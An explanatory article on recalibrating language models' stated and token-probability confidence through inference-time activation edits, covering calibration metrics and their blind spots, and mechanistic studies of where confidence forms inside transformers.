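# Recalibrating a language model's confidence at inference time by editing its internal components

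## What does it mean to recalibrate a model from the inside?

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Many models are overconfident, giving high confidence to answers that turn out to be wrong. Recalibrating a model from the inside means changing part of the network's computation as it runs so that its confidence is closer to its accuracy.

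In an example from *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician, and answers "architect". The question comes from PopQA, a set of some 14,000 short factual questions. A second prompt, which includes the wrong answer, asks how sure the model is on a scale from 0 to 99. Suppose it replies 90, but replies 50 when the same prompt is run with the output of a few components deep in the network turned down. These numbers are illustrative, because the paper reports results for whole datasets and gives no before-and-after reading for this question. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of the same kind in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which solved mathematics problems and then reported "yes" or "no" to whether it was confident. Rescaling some of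 its attention heads left the answers unchanged but turned 82.2% of the "yes" reports on wrong answers into "no", along with 10.8% of the "yes" reports on right answers.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each block computes an update and adds it to the residual stream (*Steer2Edit*, 2026). Because the updates are added together, a researcher can alter one without changing the earlier ones, but later blocks take the altered vector as input, so the change affects their updates too.

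An attention block contains several heads, each of which brings information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It is made up of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector in proportion to how active it is. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models Zhao and colleagues studied, has 36 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 576 heads and 36 MLP blocks. Their edits change ten of these components.

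After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. If a prompt ends in "Confidence:", the logits at the colon, called the readout position, determine which number follows, or at least its first digit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this position and the line break just after the answer.

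### Two kinds of confidence

Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in its output: a number, a "yes", a phrase such as "somewhat high". Most papers call it verbalized confidence. Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer tokens, whatever it reports about its certainty. For multiple-choice questions, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, define it as the highest probability that any answer option y receives, given the question x:

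c(x) = max p(y | x), taken over all options y

A model could put a probability of 0.97 on option B and still write "60" when a user asks how sure it is.

The two kinds of confidence can differ widely on the same questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared them on MATH, a set of competition problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 68.4 percentage points by token probability and 14.9 points by stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the opposite order when testing the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions. The gap was 24 points by token probability and 65 points by stated confidence, with the model giving a percentage for each option in turn. Neither kind is more reliable in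 general, and a method that fixes one does not necessarily fix the other.

Li and colleagues, for example, use the probability of "yes" against "no" at the readout position. This probability is computed from logits, but it concerns the model's report about its answer, so it is a graded form of stated confidence.

Researchers judge whether the answer is right separately, by comparing it with a reference answer. The risk that an edit will change the answer depends on the kind of confidence being edited. In the Feilden example, the answer is already in the prompt when the edit begins, so an edit that acts only during the confidence step cannot change it. Token-probability confidence comes from the same distribution that selects the answer, so an edit that lowers the probability of option B may cause the model to choose option C instead.

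### How overconfident are current models?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, instruction tuning made the models more accurate but worse calibrated. Qwen3 4B's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0%, while its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Gemma 3 4B's error rose from 0.06 to 0.42, and Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest increase, from 0.06 to 0.11. These errors are calculated from token probabilities for all four options of each question, so they are not directly comparable with scores calculated on the chosen answer alone.

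A gap of this kind is not enough to determine which way the model errs. In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the researchers showed each model an answer, presented either as its own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked for its confidence in that answer as a percentage. Stated confidence averaged 18 points higher when the same answer was presented as the model's own.

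Small instruction-tuned models also use very little of the confidence scale, so their stated confidence gives a user little information about whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Qwen3-4B answered "yes" on 97.5% of the mathematics problems that Li and colleagues used for evaluation.

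Preference training may be part of the cause. It tunes a model toward replies that people prefer, often using a reward model, a second network that scores replies. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence scores, from 0 to 10, that models gave before and after this training. The scores were spread out before training but clustered at the top of the scale afterwards. The researchers then gave reward models copies of the same reply with different, randomly chosen confidence scores. The reward models rated the copy with the higher confidence score more highly, whether the reply was good or bad.

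Preference training can worsen overconfidence, but its effect on calibration is less uniform than that mechanism suggests. In the same paper, it raised the calibration error of a Llama3-8B model from 0.861 to 0.884 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the model had to answer directly. On CommonsenseQA the error fell from 0.208 to 0.173, but accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points, which could account for the whole improvement.

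### Three ways to edit an activation

An activation is any intermediate vector the network computes, such as an attention head's output or the residual stream at one layer and position. Here h is the activation before the edit and h′ is the activation after it.

Adding a vector shifts the activation by a fixed amount:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a steering vector, and the number α sets the strength and sign of the shift. Miao and Ungar built theirs by subtracting a model's activations when it states low confidence from its activations when it states high confidence, so a negative α pushes confidence down. When they applied a vector from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the instruction-tuned version at α = −0.5, mean stated confidence fell from 87.8 to 39.2. The shift in activations was large, half the length of a typical activation, because they had scaled v to the average length of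 an activation at that layer. The drop in confidence alone doesn't prove that calibration improved, because a model that is right 80% of the time would be underconfident if it averaged 39.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with an average over n reference prompts:

h′ = μ, where μ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Zhao and colleagues took their average from prompts in which they had swapped the model's wrong answer for the correct one. The component then contributes the same vector for every question, and whatever it would have computed for this particular question is lost. Setting the output to zero removes that information too, but *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) points out that an output of exactly zero never occurs in training, so part of the effect may be simple disruption. An average is closer to the values that do occur in training.

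Head scaling multiplies the output z of one attention head by a number g:

z′ = gz

Setting g to 1 leaves the head unchanged, setting it to 0 turns the head off, and values above 1 amplify it. Ren and colleagues restrict g to 0 or 1 when the model runs. Li and colleagues learn a separate g for each head.

### When an activation edit equals a weight edit

These edits don't change the stored weights, but some of them are exactly equivalent to a weight edit. Changing the model file once and then running the model normally would produce the same outputs as making the edit at inference time.

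Head scaling is the simplest case. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix. That equals a sum in which each head's output zₖ meets its own slice Wₖ of the matrix. Scaling the head and scaling the slice then give the same result:

Wₖ(gzₖ) = (gWₖ)zₖ

Heads that are switched off on every input can be deleted, which Ren and colleagues note leaves a smaller model with no extra work at run time. To switch off a head correctly, its slice must be zeroed before the output matrix mixes the heads together. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the block's output, after the mixing. On GPT-2 small, the effects measured with that code were almost uncorrelated with those from the correct procedure (r = 0.057), and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common.

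A constant vector added at every token equals a change of bias, the constant term b that a linear layer may add to its output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes the steering vector in this form:

(Wz + b) + αv = Wz + (b + αv)

A bias can hold a constant offset, and an engineer can add a bias where the model has none. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, which is correct for the matrix W but not for a bias. An engineer can mean-ablate a head at every token in the same way, by setting its slice Wₖ to zero and adding Wₖμ to the bias, where μ is the head's average output.

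The condition "at every token" matters because Zhao and colleagues edit only the last position of the prompt, just before the confidence number. The model uses the same stored weights at every position, so a permanent version of their edit would also act while the model processes the question and composes its answer.

Edits that depend on the input need a little more care. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) draws the basic contrast: a change to an activation may be a function of that activation, whereas a change to the weights is a constant. Yet some functions still fold in. If the edit has the form h′ = Ah + c, with the same matrix A and vector c everywhere, then

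A(Wz + b) + c = (AW)z + (Ab + c)

which is again a linear layer with a bias. Removing a direction d of length 1 from an activation, h′ = h − d(dᵀh), is an edit of this type, even though the amount it removes differs from input to input. *WAQS* (2026) relies on the same fact to build a more flexible kind of steering into the weights.

The equivalence no longer holds when the edit includes a threshold. Li and colleagues scale each head by 1 + (g − 1)s, where s is the estimated probability that a "yes" is wrong, or zero if that estimate is below 0.5. A fixed matrix can't reproduce this switching, so the edit has to run alongside the model.

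### Reading and writing

The estimate s comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. A linear probe computes

p = σ(wᵀh + b)

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Probing only reads the activation, and the model's output is the same with or without it. (Post-hoc calibration, which remaps a confidence score after the model has produced it, also leaves the computation alone.) The edits above write to activations, and so change everything downstream of them.

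Reading a model's activations and editing them support different conclusions. An accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information when it produces a confidence value. An intervention shows that a component affects the output, but gives little evidence of what the component represents.

In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a probe at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B separated wrong "yes" reports from right ones well. But adding a steering vector at that layer and at the readout position changed only 0.1% of the wrong "yes" reports, even at the best strength they tried. Scaling attention heads in the next four layers had a large effect. A better vector might still work at layer 18, but the result shows that a layer where correctness is easy to detect may be a poor place to intervene. Miao and Ungar similarly found that the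 direction that best predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that best predicts stated confidence. Their method therefore uses the first direction to estimate accuracy and makes its edit along a direction for stated confidence.

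## How is calibration measured before and after an edit, and what can the scores hide?

To test whether an edit improves calibration, researchers run the same questions through the model with and without it. For each question, a run records a confidence c between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the edit acts only during the confidence step, it can change the confidences but not the outcomes. A calibration score reduces all the pairs from a run to one number, and each of the common scores leaves something out.

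### The standard scores

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from that diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

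ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Because ECE uses the absolute value, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that is right half the time has an ECE of 0.30 whether it states 80% confidence on every answer or 20%. An edit that overshoots into underconfidence can therefore get the same score as one that was too weak, which is a good reason to also report mean confidence minus accuracy, with its sign.

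The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best strategy is to state the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for stating c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest when c = p. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, chose the Brier score for this reason when they tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a calibrated-random baseline. Papers on multiple-choice questions may define the score differently. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, add up the squared errors over all the options, so their score can reach 2 instead of 1 and is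 not comparable with the version above.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is another proper scoring rule, with a much heavier penalty for confident errors:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) becomes infinite if a model gives even one wrong answer with 100% confidence, which makes it hard to use for stated confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. NLL works better for token-probability confidence, which is rarely exactly 0 or 1.

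AUROC measures discrimination. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged even if calibration gets much worse.

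### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 20 right. Model A always states 90% confidence. Model B always states 20%. Model C states 60% on 25 questions and gets 15 of them right. On the other 75, it states about 7% and gets 5 right.

| Model | ECE | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 90% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.50 |
| B: always 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
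| C: 60% or 7% | about 0 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one, which gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. Model C ranks 1,050 pairs in the right order, ties on 500 and reverses 50. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is (1,050 + 250) / 1,600 = 0.81.

An edit that turned model A into model B would cut ECE from 0.70 to zero, a perfect score. But model B gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can't tell from it which answers to trust. Model C has practically the same ECE as model B, yet a user could set aside its 75 low-confidence answers and keep the other 25, of which 60% are right. An edit can therefore reduce ECE to zero even if it makes confidence uninformative or leaves it as uninformative as before.

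The Brier score does separate B from C, and a decomposition from weather forecasting shows why. Group the answers by stated confidence, so that group k has n_k answers, confidence c_k and accuracy a_k, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then

Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

miscalibration = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between the groups. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which is the share of answers that are right. It equals 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three models. Model A scores 0.49 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.65. Model B has no miscalibration but also no resolution, so it scores 0.16. Model C has a resolution of 0.053, which lowers its score to 0.107.

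An edit that does not change the model's answers cannot change the uncertainty term of the Brier score. Any improvement in the score must therefore come from lower miscalibration or higher resolution, and ECE measures only miscalibration.

The decomposition suits stated confidence because models use few distinct values. The six models in Dai and Wang's main experiments used between 15 and 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its replies. Token probabilities are nearly all different, so each answer would form its own group. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the miscalibration term then equals the entire score, which makes the decomposition useless. Researchers can bin the probabilities instead, but the three terms then add up only approximately to the score.

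### Low ECE without information

Real models can resemble model B. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. It compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 questions: stated confidence, a probe on the model's activations, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. About 28% of the answers were right.

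| Source of confidence | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score, while agreement among samples had the reverse. After a calibration step, the stated values clustered near the base rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset they never exceeded 0.50. Agreement was less well calibrated, but its resolution was twice as high, which more than offset the worse calibration in the Brier score.

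Training against a calibration score can improve the score without making confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its replies among a few dominant confidence values, which was enough to correct the average. Some simpler methods tested in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) also lowered ECE, by reducing confidence uniformly across all questions. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial recalibrations can look state-of-the-art when a paper reports only calibration error and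 accuracy, and recommends adding a score such as NLL.

Edits that apply the same change to every question are especially prone to this problem, because they can lower ECE just by moving all confidences toward the overall accuracy. The choice of score can also change which edit looks better. When Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, mean ablation gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. Subtracting a steering vector at strength 0.5 gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The answers were the same in both cases, so the steered model probably kept more of the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers. AUROC would check this directly, but the paper evaluates its edits with ECE, Brier scores and reliability curves.

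### Counting corrections and damage

When confidence is a plain "yes" or "no", there is a more direct way to judge an edit. Li and colleagues use two rates:

correction rate = wrong answers whose "yes" becomes "no" / all wrong answers with "yes" before the edit

damage rate = right answers whose "yes" becomes "no" / all right answers with "yes" before the edit

On a numerical scale, a researcher must first choose a threshold for "confident". With a threshold of 50%, changing model A into model B corrects all 80 wrong answers and damages all 20 right ones, so the correction and damage rates are both 100%. Changing A into C corrects 70 of 80 (87.5%) and damages 5 of 20 (25%). An edit that turned "yes" into "no" at random would have equal rates on average, so the gap between the two rates measures how selective an edit is.

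The correction rate is a share of wrong "yes" reports and the damage rate is a share of right ones, so their practical meaning depends on accuracy. The rates quoted earlier for Qwen3-4B were 82.2% correction and 10.8% damage. With 500 wrong and 500 right "yes" reports, an edit with those rates would correct 411 and damage 54. With 100 wrong and 900 right, it would correct 82 and damage 97, so the user would lose more justified confidence than unjustified confidence.

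The rates also don't change when the probability moves without crossing the threshold. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the report is still "yes". When Li and colleagues applied their head scaling at the third of the six tokens that lead up to the confidence value, both rates were 0.0% and ECE rose only from 21.9% to 22.7%. But AUROC fell from 66.5% to 38.2%, so wrong answers now tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

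### Bins and sampling error

ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. Suppose the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains 100 answers. Half have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 98% of the time. Confidence is off by 10 points in each half, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so its measured error is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only lower the apparent error, because opposite deviations within a bin cancel.

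Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer answers in each bin, so chance raises the score more. ECE adds up absolute gaps, which means random deviations accumulate instead of averaging out. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 questions, spread evenly over ten bins, would have an ECE of about 0.03 from chance alone. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that the measured value falls as the dataset grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. A comparison is fair only when both scores use the same number of questions and the same bins.

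Studies of edits use different numbers of bins to compute expected calibration error. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues use 10, while Miao and colleagues use 25. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the probe's error rises from 0.034 to 0.050 when the number of bins increases from 10 to 15. The probe nearly matches stated confidence with 10 bins but is clearly worse with 15.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a limit on how accurately the squared version of ECE can be estimated. If a model's confidence can take any value in some interval around c, then for every estimation method there is a possible relation between confidence and accuracy on which its average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 at c = 0.5, however large the sample. The limit matters less in practice than it may seem, because the bad cases are those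 where the error varies sharply between neighbouring confidence values. It also does not apply when a model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, since a researcher can then measure accuracy separately at each value.

For continuous confidence values there are alternatives to fixed bins. Bins with equal numbers of answers have lower bias, though they cannot split a single value that covers two thirds of the replies. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* uses SmoothECE, which replaces bins with smoothing. Chatterjee and Barber propose sorting the answers by confidence and multiplying the errors of neighbours:

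rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

In a calibrated model, the products of neighbouring errors average zero. Where the model is overconfident, neighbouring errors both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive.

A bootstrap estimates the sampling error of any of these scores by repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement and recomputing the score. Each draw should use the same questions before and after an edit, so that the interval describes the change in score. In a larger pooled test, Ghosh and colleagues found a gap of 0.007 between the best and worst ECE, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027. The interval includes zero, so the result is no evidence of a difference. A fall from 0.57 to 0.02 on PopQA's 14,267 questions is far too large to be sampling error, but the difference between two edits scoring 0.018 and 0.020 could be.

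### Strength and wording

Most edits have a strength that the researcher must choose. Zhao and colleagues tried steering strengths from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result for each dataset, measured on that same full dataset. The datasets have so many questions that choosing the best of ten settings improves the score little through luck alone. The larger concern is that changing the strength shifts mean confidence, so a researcher who has the right answers can often find a setting at which mean confidence matches accuracy on that dataset. The same setting may not match accuracy on a harder or easier dataset. The best score therefore shows what the edit can achieve with labelled examples from the target dataset, but not whether it will work on new questions.

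Miao and colleagues avoid this by using only separate validation questions to choose the layer and strength. Reporting the best of several strengths matters less when it favours the method that still performs worse, as it did with the steering vector Li and colleagues used as a baseline.

Measured confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and as a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The rank correlations between the three were −0.07, 0.13 and 0.25, so a question that drew high confidence in one format often did not in another. Even when the model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it passed 26.8% of the time. The models were small and from a single family, but the result suggests that an edit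 tested with one confidence prompt may not achieve the same improvement with another.

### One answer or many samples

All the scores so far compare confidence with a single outcome, but a model that samples its answers may get the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish the chance that a particular answer is right from the chance that the model will answer the question correctly. They estimate the second by sampling 100 answers per question and counting the right ones.

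Suppose a model gets a question right in 70 of 100 attempts and its confidence is 0.70. Judged against the success rate, its squared error is zero. Judged against one attempt at a time, the error is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, which averages 0.21. Yang and colleagues prove that this gap is always the variance of the outcome. If μ is the success rate on a question, then on average over questions

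Brier against μ = expected Brier against one answer − μ(1 − μ)

If an edit doesn't change the answers, μ(1 − μ) is the same before and after, so the expected improvement in Brier score is the same by either standard. Only the absolute scores differ, and they are lower when the same confidences are scored against success rates.

The formula holds when the model has one confidence per question, but not when confidence depends on the particular answer, as when Zhao and colleagues put the answer in the prompt and ask how sure the model is of it. In that case the right target is the answer's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), because a correct answer deserves high confidence even if the model would find it only once in ten attempts. The training method of Wang and colleagues sets the target confidence for each answer halfway between its outcome and the model's success rate on the question.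 On a question with a success rate of 70%, a right answer gets a target of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.35.

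## Where inside a model is its stated confidence formed?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, tests two hypotheses about how a model arrives at its stated confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model works out a value at the readout position by attending back to the question and answer after the prompt asks for a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it forms an estimate earlier, while processing the answer, and retrieves it when asked. If the just-in-time hypothesis is right, an edit has to act at or near the readout position. If the model instead retrieves a cached estimate, an edit could also correct that estimate where it is stored, before the prompt mentions confidence.

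The line break straight after the answer is a good place to test whether a model forms its confidence before or after it is asked for a rating. A transformer position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request for a rating. If changing that activation systematically shifts the rating, the model must have stored something relevant to confidence before the request.

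The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model answered each question, then received the question and its answer in a new prompt that asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), without reasoning. It got 77.4% of 7,858 questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried some information about correctness.

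The experiments show a signal forming as the model processes a finished answer, before the request for its confidence. But the model was reading its answer back in a new prompt, so the experiments don't quite show that the signal forms while the model writes. The new prompt also begins by introducing the answer as one the model gave earlier, which could itself trigger some evaluation.

### Patching, noising and swapping activations

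Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Kumaran and colleagues applied it to 200 questions that had drawn high confidence. After a normal run, they repeated the prompt with the answer corrupted, replacing the input vector of each answer token with an average from 100 other prompts. Confidence fell to the lowest class. They then ran the corrupted prompt again but restored a single activation from the normal run, at one position and one layer, and measured

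recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (normal − corrupted) × 100%

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If confidence had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, this would raise it to about 0.27. Restoring the next token, a control, recovered −1.4%. Restoring the readout position after layer 30 recovered almost all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model computes its reply directly from that position's final vector.

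Noising removes information from a normal run to test whether the model needs it, whereas patching tests whether one activation is enough to bring a behaviour back. Some researchers remove the information by adding random noise, but Kumaran and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at one position and layer with its mean over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence prompts.

Two more experiments tested what the activation carries. In the first, a steering experiment, the researchers built a vector by contrasting 25 high-confidence answers with 25 low-confidence ones. All 50 answers were right, so the vector can't just separate right from wrong. They added or subtracted it at 6% or 15% of an activation's usual length, much less than the 50% that Miao and Ungar used. In the second, they replaced the line-break activation for one question with the activation from another. When one question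 was high-confidence and the other low-confidence, the swap moved the rating up or down toward the confidence level of the question that supplied the activation. Swaps between questions with the same confidence level had less effect, so the shift did not come merely from inserting a foreign activation.

| Experiment | Line break after the answer | Next token (control) | Readout position |
|---|---|---|---|
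| Steering | strongest at layers 21–25 | no effect | strongest at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | 24.3% recovery at layer 25 | −1.4% recovery | near-complete recovery after layer 30 |
| Noising | partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | no effect | partial disruption after layer 30 |
| Swap | shift toward the donor, peak at layer 26 | no effect | same shift, at later layers |

In all four experiments, the line break affects stated confidence several layers before the readout position does, which fits a confidence value that forms at the line break and then passes to the readout position. The stronger steering moved activations slightly outside their usual range. Their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of ordinary pairs were at 0.997 or above. But general disruption from pushing the model into abnormal states is a poor explanation for the edits' effects, because activations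 at the control token moved just as far without any effect on confidence.

The line break also stood out from the control token when confidence was given on a 0–100 scale, on mathematics problems, on MMLU, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering was weaker in that model. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, patching and swapping worked at the line break, but noising had no effect. Probes found confidence information throughout the written reasoning, especially near its end, so the readout position can probably get it from there. Erasing the signal at the line break alone is therefore unlikely to reduce overconfidence in a reasoning model. On MMLU and in Magistral, most of the swap effect came from raising low confidence, whereas correcting overconfidence requires lowering high confidence.

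### Tracing the route with attention blocking

Attention blocking sets the attention weights from one position to another to zero in chosen layers, so that no information passes directly between them. Blocking attention from the readout position to the question and answer changed about 10% of Gemma 3 27B's confidence ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the control token. It should have changed many more if the model computed confidence just in time at the readout position. Blocking attention from the readout position to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Because these layers come earlier, the results suggest that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the readout position.

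Those figures come from a short prompt whose answer is a digit from 0 to 9. In the ten-class prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the readout position, and the direct link between them made no difference. But hiding the line break from every later position changed 20% of ratings, so the signal probably travels through the tokens in between.

Some of the information behind the rating bypasses the line break. When the researchers hid the answer from all later positions, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40% still changed. Tokens inside the confidence instructions may therefore attend to the answer directly, which would be just-in-time computation at a position other than the one the experiment ruled out. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant pathway, not the only one. The readout position, where Zhao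 and colleagues intervene, is the more dependable target for an edit because every route ends there.

### What the stored signal contains

To test whether the stored signal is just a copy of token-probability confidence, Kumaran and colleagues computed six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the mean, the minimum and the variance. The summaries together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the line-break activation at layer 40 explained another 38%.

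Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Here the log-probabilities came from the run that produced the answer, while the ratings came from a later prompt. This mismatch doesn't explain the weak relationship between them, because the mean log-probability accounted for even less of the variance in ratings from its own run (4.9%) than in the later ratings (8.4%). Steering, patching and noising the last position before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the first answer token, also did not change stated confidence.

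Kumaran and colleagues interpret the additional 38% as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the analysis shows only that the activation predicts the rating, and the extra information may not be about correctness. The mean log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

A follow-up by the first author gives a reason to doubt the answer-quality reading. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and later choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". He tested four models without reasoning on two benchmarks. In all eight combinations, ratings on a ten-class scale predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For calibrated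 token probabilities, the difference was near zero or negative in seven of the eight. When he removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the choice but distinguished right answers from wrong ones at close to chance.

In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the activation after the answer already predicted the later choice. The direction that predicted it was almost at right angles to the direction for correctness. Steering Gemma 4 along a stated-confidence direction changed how often it abstained. Editing the stored signal may therefore change what a model does with its answers as well as the confidence it reports. Turning the signal down would not make it follow correctness more closely. Information about correctness would have to come from another direction, as the geometry Miao and Ungar found also suggests.

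### Does confidence respond to the answer?

If stated confidence is about a particular answer, it should change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each question with several answers, up to 30 on TriviaQA, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible ratings. For two such distributions P and Q, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

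JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap. The values clustered near zero, so the researchers conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

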